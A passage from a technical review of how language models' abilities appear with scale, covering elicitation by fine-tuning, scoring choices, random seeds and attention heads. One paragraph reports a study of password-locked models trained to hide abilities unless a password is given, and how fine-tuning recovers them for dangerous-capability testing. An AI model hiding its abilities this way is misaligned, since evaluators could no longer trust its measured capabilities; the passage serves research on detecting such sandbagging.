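*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95% of the improvement. Because so few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, most of the ability must come from the pretrained weights.

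Changing the prompt didn't move the elbow, although a better prompt might be expected to reveal an ability that is already there. Going from zero to five worked examples had no meaningful effect. Prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer as P-tuning v2 does, improved models already past the elbow but didn't move the elbow either. Snell and colleagues suggest that moving it may require changing the weights. Another possible explanation is that their prefixes were badly trained, since training became unstable when they tried larger ones. Poor training probably also caused some of the failures of soft prompts in small T5 models.

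#### What the models learned on MMLU

MMLU has no ordinary training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions. The roughly 14,000 training questions came from the same 57 subjects as the validation questions and had the same format. Fine-tuning on them could have taught the models facts about the subjects, how to match answers to letters, or both. The smallest training sample had only about 900 questions, or 16 per subject, which is probably too few to teach much of the subject matter.

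Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got a similar shift without training on MMLU questions. They fine-tuned models released before November 2023 on questions from other multiple-choice tests, and estimated how much pretraining computation a model needed before its MMLU accuracy rose above chance:

| Fine-tuning examples | Computation at the threshold (10²⁰ operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 130 |
| 6,400 | 56 |
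| 16,000 | 11 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 |

Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered the threshold by a factor of 23, from about the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to that of a 410-million-parameter model. Accuracy also rose much more smoothly with computation. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards.

The models may have learned some facts from the other tests, but they probably gained more from practice with the format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of asking for a letter, MMLU accuracy improved more smoothly with scale even without fine-tuning. Much of the knowledge seems to grow gradually with model size, while the ability to express it as a letter appears only in larger models.

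The format alone can't explain the thresholds, though. Du and colleagues gave their models the reading test RACE in a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, and accuracy improved steadily from the start. They think MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder. GSM8K has a threshold that fine-tuning moves, even though it doesn't use lettered answers.

#### Small gains that aren't ability

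Fine-tuning can also raise a score without improving the ability that the test is meant to measure. A model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% of the test questions right. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the flat part of the curve, and they think the models were mostly learning simple patterns like this one. They added a term to the formula to allow for it:

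Perf = *A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B* + Δ

Δ applies only to fine-tuned models and is the rise in the flat part of the curve. If a fine-tuned model scores slightly higher than the prompted one, the difference may therefore be only Δ. Showing that fine-tuning has moved the threshold requires evidence that scores begin to improve with model quality at a different point.

#### Measuring how much a model learns

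The number of examples a model needs gives some indication of whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If the model only needs to identify the task, a few examples should be enough. But the elbow kept moving as Snell and colleagues added more data, which suggests the models were also learning something about how to do the task.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Their starting point is that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce exactly the same prompted score. They train the model on a series of examples, record its loss on each one just before it learns from that example, and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples:

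EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*test) + (ℓ₂ − *L*test) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*test)

EDL is the excess description length, ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the update, and *L*test is the final loss on new examples. EDL is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It measures how much the model learned from the examples that also helps it with new ones.

Suppose two models start by guessing between four classes, which gives a loss of 2 bits, and both end at 0.3 bits. One gets there after a single example, so its EDL is 1.7 bits. The other improves evenly over 1,000 examples, so its loss is 0.85 bits above the final value on average and its EDL is 850 bits. An accuracy test before and after training could give the same results for both, but the first model probably had the ability already and the second had to learn it. (These numbers are invented.)

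*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions. Revealing an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes took only one example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the models had learned about the task beforehand. Using the measure on checkpoints on both sides of an elbow could show which explanation fits each task.

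Models usually learn the format of the answers before they learn the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer, not on any standard wording around it.

In practice, fine-tuning probably does some of both. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that when models learned to match medical terms to their identification codes, the best predictor of how quickly they learned a pair was whether they already had some knowledge of it that didn't reliably appear in their answers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint can make an ability appear in it, so what a model lacks can also be part of its internal processing rather than a fact.

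For MMLU, the evidence favours the view that fine-tuning mainly reveals knowledge the models already have, at least in models close to the threshold. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K because Snell and colleagues trained the GSM8K models on full worked solutions, which could have taught them how to solve the problems as well as how to present an answer. Snell and colleagues also ran the LoRA and prefix experiments only on MMLU.

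### Judging a model from prompts alone

A model that scores at chance when prompted may still be usable for the task, because some users can fine-tune it, and a few hundred examples may be enough. This matters most in tests of whether a model could do something dangerous.

Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this with models whose abilities they knew. They trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored an ability completely, and could also restore abilities the demonstrations didn't cover. The method may fail when good demonstrations aren't available, for example if a model can do something better than any person who could demonstrate it. The models had shown these abilities before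 they were trained to hide them, so the results are weaker evidence about models that have never shown an ability.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have found hidden abilities in real models too, sometimes long after release.

Fine-tuning a model before testing it has the opposite risk, because a high score shows what the model can do after training but not what it could do before. Someone choosing a model to prompt needs the prompted score, while someone assessing what a released model could be made to do needs both scores. A low fine-tuned score isn't conclusive either, because more training examples might move the elbow far enough to include that model.

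Predictions from fine-tuning also cover only a modest increase in scale. The GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters used about 13 times as much pretraining computation as the one with 13 billion, so even a prediction reaching 4.3 times ahead in computation would have covered only part of that step. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its computation, but that prediction was for a task where smaller models were already improving. For tasks still at chance, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach that uses simpler tasks whose scores rise earlier and correlate strongly with later success on the harder one.

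## How the choice of score can create a jump

Scoring the same outputs differently can sometimes remove a size threshold, whereas fine-tuning moves one by changing the model. Accuracy gives full credit for a right answer and none for a nearly right one, so increasingly large models can get steadily closer to the right answers before their accuracy changes.

### What counts as an emergent ability

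*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made "emergent abilities" a standard term. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. On prompted tasks, this means accuracy stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it.

On the classification benchmark MMLU, for example, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with up to about 10 billion parameters do no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion score far above chance. These results don't show how sudden the change is, because Chinchilla has no model between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Gopher has none between 7 and 280 billion. The largest Chinchilla model used about 66 times as much pretraining computation as the next one down, and the largest Gopher model used about 43 times as much.

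In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that accuracy might rise smoothly if there were enough intermediate model sizes. But one still could not predict the rise from the flat part of the curve.

Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench by how accuracy changed with scale. They judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to be improving smoothly. On another 45, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy.

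### Answers that are several tokens long

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the score. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

*L*(*N*) = (*N* / *c*)^α

Here *c* is positive and α is negative. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the probability of getting one token right is *p* = *e*^(−*L*(*N*)), which also rises smoothly. Exact-match scoring counts an answer only if all its tokens are right. If the answer has *n* tokens and mistakes are independent, then

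exact match ≈ *p*ⁿ

An alternative score is the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly *n*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores are:

| Probability of each token being right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
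| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Each change removes an average of two wrong tokens per answer. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. At *p* = 0.5, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

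Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy jumped with size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was smooth. On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate the formula predicts, although the formula's assumption that mistakes are independent isn't strictly true.

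This is good evidence that exact match created the jumps in arithmetic. The researchers also created jumps on purpose in small image models. The models' average error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly with size, but the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. That experiment shows that the choice of score can create a jump, but not how often it does so in language models.

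### How common the pattern is in BIG-Bench

To cover more tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues checked which scores the reported jumps appeared under. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench jumps listed by Wei appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. But this figure is not compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores. If that share is also high, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

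They also searched for jumps automatically, with a formula from the BIG-Bench project:

emergence score = ±(highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 main scores showed possible emergence on any task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* argues that the formula can miss obvious jumps. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared change is 100 and the emergence score is 85 / 10, or 8.5, compared with 3 for four evenly spaced results. A score of 8.5 is below Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off, even though the last step is much larger than the others. Their search may therefore have undercounted the scores that show jumps.

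### Labels that are one token long

The argument about long answers doesn't apply directly to most classification tasks. If the label is a single token, *n* is 1 and *p*ⁿ is *p*. Here, the argmax can hide progress by turning the probabilities of the label words into a single choice.

Suppose there are two classes, and a model gives the right label for one text a probability of 0.45. A larger model gives it 0.55. For that text, accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. The Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities themselves, changes much less:

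Brier score = Σ (*y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)²

The sum runs over the classes, *p*ⱼ is the probability of class *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. The smaller model's score is (1 − 0.45)² + (0 − 0.55)² = 0.605, and the larger model's is (1 − 0.55)² + (0 − 0.45)² = 0.405. If the probability of the right class had risen from 0.35 to 0.45 instead, the Brier score would have fallen from 0.845 to 0.605 and accuracy wouldn't have changed.

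A whole test set jumps like this only if most of its texts cross the halfway point at about the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, puts this in general form:

*A*ₛ = *P*(*Z*ₛ > τ)

*A*ₛ is accuracy at scale *s*, *Z*ₛ is an underlying score that varies smoothly with scale, and τ is the cut-off that *Z*ₛ must exceed for a text to be classified correctly. *A*ₛ rises more abruptly when *Z*ₛ varies less between texts. In the two-class example, *Z*ₛ can be the log odds of the right label, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), with τ at zero. If *p* rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the log odds rise from −0.2 to 0.2. If the log odds of the texts are normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy jumps from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 1, it rises only from 42% to 58%.

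The argmax also doesn't explain why accuracy would stay at chance before rising. A model that guesses between two equally common classes gets half the texts right. If it has no bias towards either label, accuracy rises as soon as its evidence starts to grow, and under a normal distribution it rises fastest at the beginning. A flat stretch needs another cause, such as a label bias that keeps most texts of one class on the wrong side of the cut-off.

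Treating the model's score as log odds adds a Brier score to the earlier invented example of label bias (with a bias of 2 and a noise of 0.5):

| Evidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.3 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.1 |

The Brier score improves from the first step, when accuracy has barely moved.

Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar in LaMDA, a family of Google decoders. On BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped with size, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

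### When a better score doesn't mean better answers

A smoothly improving Brier score can be misleading too, because the score can also improve when a model simply becomes less confident in its guesses. Suppose two models guess at random between two equally common classes. The first always gives its guess a probability of 0.99. Its Brier score is 0.0002 when it is right and 1.96 when it is wrong, or 0.98 on average. The second gives both classes 0.5 and always scores 0.5. The second model's Brier score is about half the first's, although neither model can tell the classes apart.

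Something similar happened with LaMDA. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks, three of them classification tasks, on which accuracy or a similar score had jumped. On all six, the loss fell with size even among models that still scored close to chance. For the classification tasks, they also plotted the average log-probability of the right and wrong options separately. At first both rose, because larger models gave fewer options a probability close to zero. The two averages diverged only at a larger scale, where accuracy also rose substantially.

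The gap between right and wrong options is a continuous measure, but it also seems to have a threshold on these three tasks. The evidence is limited, since one task has only 32 examples, but it offers another explanation for the smooth Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the same family of models. Those scores may partly reflect falling overconfidence. A tester can check for this by plotting the gap as well as the loss.

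Probabilities also seem to be least informative in weak models. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the log-probability of models' answers with whether the answers were correct. The relationship was generally stronger where accuracy was higher. Its strength had a correlation with accuracy of 0.66 for pretrained models and 0.59 for models with further training. Forecasters would most like to use probabilities for models near chance, where this relationship is likely to be weakest.

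### Probability that goes to the wrong options

The probability of the right label can rise while the prediction gets worse. In the film-review example from the first section, "great" had a probability of 0.04 and "terrible" 0.01. Suppose a larger model gives "great" 0.08 and "terrible" 0.10. The right word, "great", is now twice as probable, but its share of the two words' combined probability has fallen from 80% to 44%, so the model misclassifies the review.

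*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) measured how much the choice of score matters for forecasting. The team tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores tracked their pretraining compute. They started with the log-probability of the right option, then took that option's share of the total probability of the listed options, and finally converted the share into accuracy or a Brier score.

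On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the right option's probability by the total for the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

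The right option's probability doesn't by itself determine whether the model answers correctly. On a question with four options, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem, because moving probability between wrong options can change the answer to one question without an opposite change on a different question.

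This result qualifies the 2023 argument. A continuous score can make the average curve look smooth without making the results on individual questions easy to predict. The log-probability of the right option is the most predictable quantity, but it only partly reflects ability at the task. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually both rise as computation increases, probably because larger models are better at recognising what sort of text could be an answer.

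They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question. It is unclear whether that would work, because the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right option. Forecasting should be easiest in a two-class task, which has only one wrong label, whereas a task such as CLINC150 has 149.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

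Some thresholds remain under continuous scores. Du and colleagues found one on MMLU, and Snell and colleagues found thresholds on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a probability-based score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents Du and colleagues' finding as a challenge to the idea that emergence is a mirage.

The evidence from tasks with longer answers is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues still found jumps when they rescored three of these tasks with measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these measures can also change abruptly when a model improves only slightly. BLEU usually looks for matching sequences of up to four tokens, and gives zero if no sequence of four matches, even when every shorter sequence does. In their simulations, small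 changes in the error rate per token also caused large changes in ROUGE.

The loss is a better test because it has no such cut-off. On a task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, Wei found a large bend in both the loss and the usual score. On a set of modified arithmetic problems, the loss was only slightly smoother than accuracy. The 2025 survey also lists French–English translation and a task about chemical elements as jumps under continuous scores, though Wei and colleagues had classed the chemistry task as smoothly improving.

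*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. Accuracy scoring can't have caused these changes, because none of the measures depends on marking an answer right or wrong. But a change in vocabulary isn't a gain in classification accuracy, so the result supports the existence of sudden changes in general more than it explains thresholds in prompted classifiers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also finds that models trained from different random starting points still fall into two groups when the score is a continuous loss.

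These results contradict the 2023 paper less than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models could have real emergent abilities, and claim only that some reported examples come from the analysis. Their case is strongest for arithmetic with exact-match scoring. For MMLU, the choice between accuracy and a continuous score can't be the whole explanation.

### When the threshold is what matters

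Even if a jump comes entirely from the choice of score, it may be the jump that users care about. Wei gives the example of asking a model for the sum of 15 and 23. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but both are useless to someone who needs 38. Wei thought a smoother score was valuable if it helped to predict the score that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like a row of hurdles, because a long chain of reasoning can fail at any step. If a model has to get 20 steps right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its overall rate from 12% to 82%. Researchers could forecast this by measuring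 each step, but often nobody knows how to divide a task into steps before a model can do it.

For a one-step classification task, the choice of score depends on how someone will use the output. If a program deletes every message labelled as spam, only the label affects what happens, so the relevant score is accuracy at the program's cut-off. A model whose probabilities improve without crossing that cut-off is no better for this purpose. If the program instead sends uncertain messages to a person, the probabilities matter too, and a model with poor accuracy may already be useful.

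## How random training outcomes and attention learning produce jumps

Some size thresholds remain under continuous scores, so scoring can't be their only cause. Another may be chance in training. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training texts, so two models of the same size, trained on the same data with different seeds, can turn out differently. If some runs learn a task and others don't, a curve based on one model per size can jump even when the odds of success rise gradually.

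### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes experiments that trained small decoders hundreds of times on the same task. In one experiment, the team trained 200 models of each size, using different seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that got many of the longer sums right and one that got almost none right.

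As the models grew, the most common accuracy across runs jumped at a particular size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also changed gradually, except for a sudden rise between two and three layers. The task therefore requires a minimum model size, but most runs succeeded only with larger models.

Exact-match scoring can create jumps by itself, so the team also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer. This loss has no cut-off, but the runs still formed two groups.

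In a counting task with 250 random seeds per model size, average accuracy fell and then rose as models became wider. Among runs that scored at least 50%, average accuracy rose across the whole range of widths. The overall average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded, so a drop in the average doesn't always mean that successful models got worse.

### How gradual odds become a jump

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose successful runs score 90% on a four-option test and failed runs score 25%. If *q* is the chance of success, the average accuracy is

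mean = 90*q* + 25(1 − *q*)

| Model | Chance of success | Mean accuracy | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 38% | 25% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 57.5% | 25% and 90% equally |
| Large | 0.8 | 77% | 90% |

The mean rises by 19.5 points at each step, but each model scores either 25% or 90%, so someone who trains one model of each size never sees a score of 38% or 57.5%. If the runs are independent, the three scores have a 64% chance of showing one clean jump from 25% to 90%, a 16% chance of all being the same, and a 20% chance of falling at some point as size increases.

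Training small models repeatedly could therefore give early warning of an ability. If each run has a 20% chance of producing the ability, ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one success. Repeated training is too expensive to be practical for the largest models.

### A test on MMLU

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* randomised part of an existing language model to avoid pretraining one 80 times. The experiments used two Qwen2.5 decoders, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each run replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model on a mix of news text and MMLU training questions.

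When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model consistently scored in that range with only 10% of MMLU questions in the mix.

The runs differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format. Those near 0%, far below chance, failed to give valid answers. Those at about 25% had learned the format, and those with higher scores had also recovered some knowledge.

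The smaller model's runs also formed groups when the team measured the loss on MMLU instead of accuracy. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from having a single peak:

*D* = min over *F* of max over *x* |*F*ₙ(*x*) − *F*(*x*)|

*F*ₙ(*x*) is the share of runs with a loss of *x* or less, and *F* can be the cumulative distribution of any single-peaked set of results. *D* is therefore the largest gap between *F*ₙ and the *F* that fits it best. With 10% MMLU questions, the result was significant at p < 0.001. The loss on the training text had one smooth peak, so the split wasn't a general effect of noisy training.

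This shows that a cut-off in the scoring didn't create the groups. The groups still might not differ in knowledge, since a run that gives all four letters a low probability will also have a high loss on the correct letter.

Randomising the last layers is an imperfect substitute for new pretraining runs. All the runs started with the same lower layers, which contain much of what the model learned in pretraining, so the runs may vary less than separately pretrained models would. They also had to relearn the last layers from far less data than the original model had, which may make failure more common. The two model sizes are hard to compare because the larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one only twice. The paper's main text gives 80 runs per mix, but an appendix gives 20 for some of the larger model's results.

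Another experiment in the same paper avoids the shared layers by training small decoders from scratch, with 80 seeds for each setting. The models turned statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. The six-layer models did better on average but were more sharply divided, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

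### How much complete pretraining runs differ

Complete pretraining runs are usually more alike than these experiments might suggest. The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of openly available decoders. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten runs per size. The random seeds changed both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training texts.

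Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds. On four tests where the models beat chance, only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, so their results look more like the result of unstable training than evidence that runs fall into two distinct groups.

Similar averages can hide differences on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

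κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. On harder tests such as Winogrande and WSC, models of every size scored at chance, so the Pythia runs can't show whether models near the threshold would split into two groups on those tasks.

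Small models also seem to depend more on their random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models from five seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds. The smallest models finished about as different from one another as they had been before training, even though they had all become much better at predicting text. Predictions of rare words differed most. A label word that is rare in ordinary text may therefore give less consistent results across runs, although the paper didn't test classification prompts.

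### Attention heads

Much of the sudden learning within a single run seems to involve attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to every token it can read. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted sum:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and *v*ⱼ is a vector the head computes from token *j*. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Before a head has learned anything useful, it often spreads its weight fairly evenly across tokens. After training, it may put most of the weight on one or two relevant tokens.

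An induction head finds the last place the current token appeared and copies the token that followed it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) gives the example of a text that contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again. At the second "vintage", the head attends to "cars" and makes it more probable as the next token. This usually takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer first has to add information about the preceding token to each token's vector.

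### Sudden learning at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* studies when such abilities appear, using the ten Pythia runs at each size. In one task, the prompt contains a string of tokens and then repeats all but the last, which the model must supply. All ten runs at both 160 and 410 million parameters learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. Learning time varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned the task earlier on average.

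The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The team saw similar jumps when models had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Since probability is a continuous score, the choice of score doesn't explain these jumps.

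Random learning times can create a size threshold because training has to stop at some point. As an invented example, suppose small models learn a task at a random step between 100,000 and 300,000, and large ones between 50,000 and 150,000. By step 143,000, when Pythia's training ends, 21.5% of the small models and 93% of the large ones would have learned the task. By step 250,000, 75% of the small models would have learned it, so longer training would move the threshold to a smaller size.

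### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To test whether attention caused the jumps, the team compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, *S*′. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced one head's pattern, *S*, with the recorded one. This changed the head's output from *SV* to *S*′*V*, where *V* contains the earlier checkpoint's own value vectors. After trying each head separately, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads for which the swap had most raised the probability of the right token.

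This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier one must already have been able to do most of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the string-copying task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy. Replacing more heads together had a larger effect, so the ability didn't depend on a single head.

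The evidence is limited to one prompt at a time. The team chose the 16 heads and measured the recovery on the same prompt, which may make the effect look stronger than it would on a new prompt. Across several prompts for the copying task, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. Models also learned to answer different prompts at different times. On a test with many questions, these separate jumps could add up to a gradual rise in accuracy, which may be one reason Pythia's benchmark averages looked stable across seeds.

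Larger models may learn attention patterns sooner because they usually have more heads. Researchers trained models on artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern was known, and adding heads consistently lowered the loss. They suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so more heads give the model more chances to find one. Longer inputs made the search harder. On one task with 512 cells in each state, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers pushed their attention towards the right cells.

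### From copying to prompted classification

Completing a repeated string is much simpler than classifying a review, but few-shot classification can use some of the same steps. The model can attend to worked examples that resemble the new text, find their labels and make those labels more probable.

Crosbie and Shutova tested this by disabling induction heads in Llama-3-8B, a decoder with 8 billion parameters. They replaced the output of 3% of its heads with an average output, so those heads no longer responded to the prompt. The model then classified sequences as "Foo" or "Bar" after ten worked examples, with a chance level of 50%:

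| Task | Full model | Without induction heads | Without randomly chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs of letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| One letter followed by a repeated letter | 91.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Pairs of word types, such as fruit and animal | 99.4 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The word task required more than literal copying, because no example in the prompt had the same two types of word in the same form as the test item. For instance, "mango monkey" could not appear before "mango shark". The heads must have helped with approximate matches too.

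Ordinary classification also depended on induction heads. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, disabling 1% of heads removed 64% of the benefit of worked examples when they were induction heads, compared with 12% when they were chosen at random. On SST-2, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy with ten examples below the zero-shot score. In hate-speech detection, however, disabling induction heads reduced the benefit of examples no more than disabling random heads did.

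Induction heads may contribute less to few-shot accuracy than Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest, however. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the worked examples demonstrate. The two groups overlap slightly, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it much more. Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate the two kinds, so some of the damage they measured may have come from heads that belong to both groups.

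The function vector heads also develop less suddenly. In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads formed quickly around step 1,000, while function vector heads, many of which had started as induction heads, appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads formed and then improved gradually.

Induction heads by themselves are unlikely to explain a size threshold, because small models acquire them as early as large ones. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens needed before they start to form is about

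*N* = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*B* is the number of texts in each training batch and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives roughly 800 million tokens, or about 390 steps. The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and the timing varied little across three seeds.

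This is compatible with the random timing found in the ten Pythia runs, because a model can acquire a basic copying head at a predictable time and still take much longer to use it reliably on a particular prompt. If attention learning causes the thresholds in few-shot classification, the delay probably arises after the copying head forms. This explanation applies less well to zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples whose labels a model could copy.

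### Abrupt learning in BERT-style models

BERT-style models also learn some things suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) pretrained the smaller version of BERT with three random seeds. In all three runs, the pretraining loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps also appeared when performance was measured with continuous scores.

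To test whether the attention patterns mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the pretraining loss:

*L* = *L*masked + λ Σ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

*L*masked is the usual loss on masked words, and γ measures the strongest attention between two grammatically related words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, with accuracy on grammatical sentence pairs in the last column:

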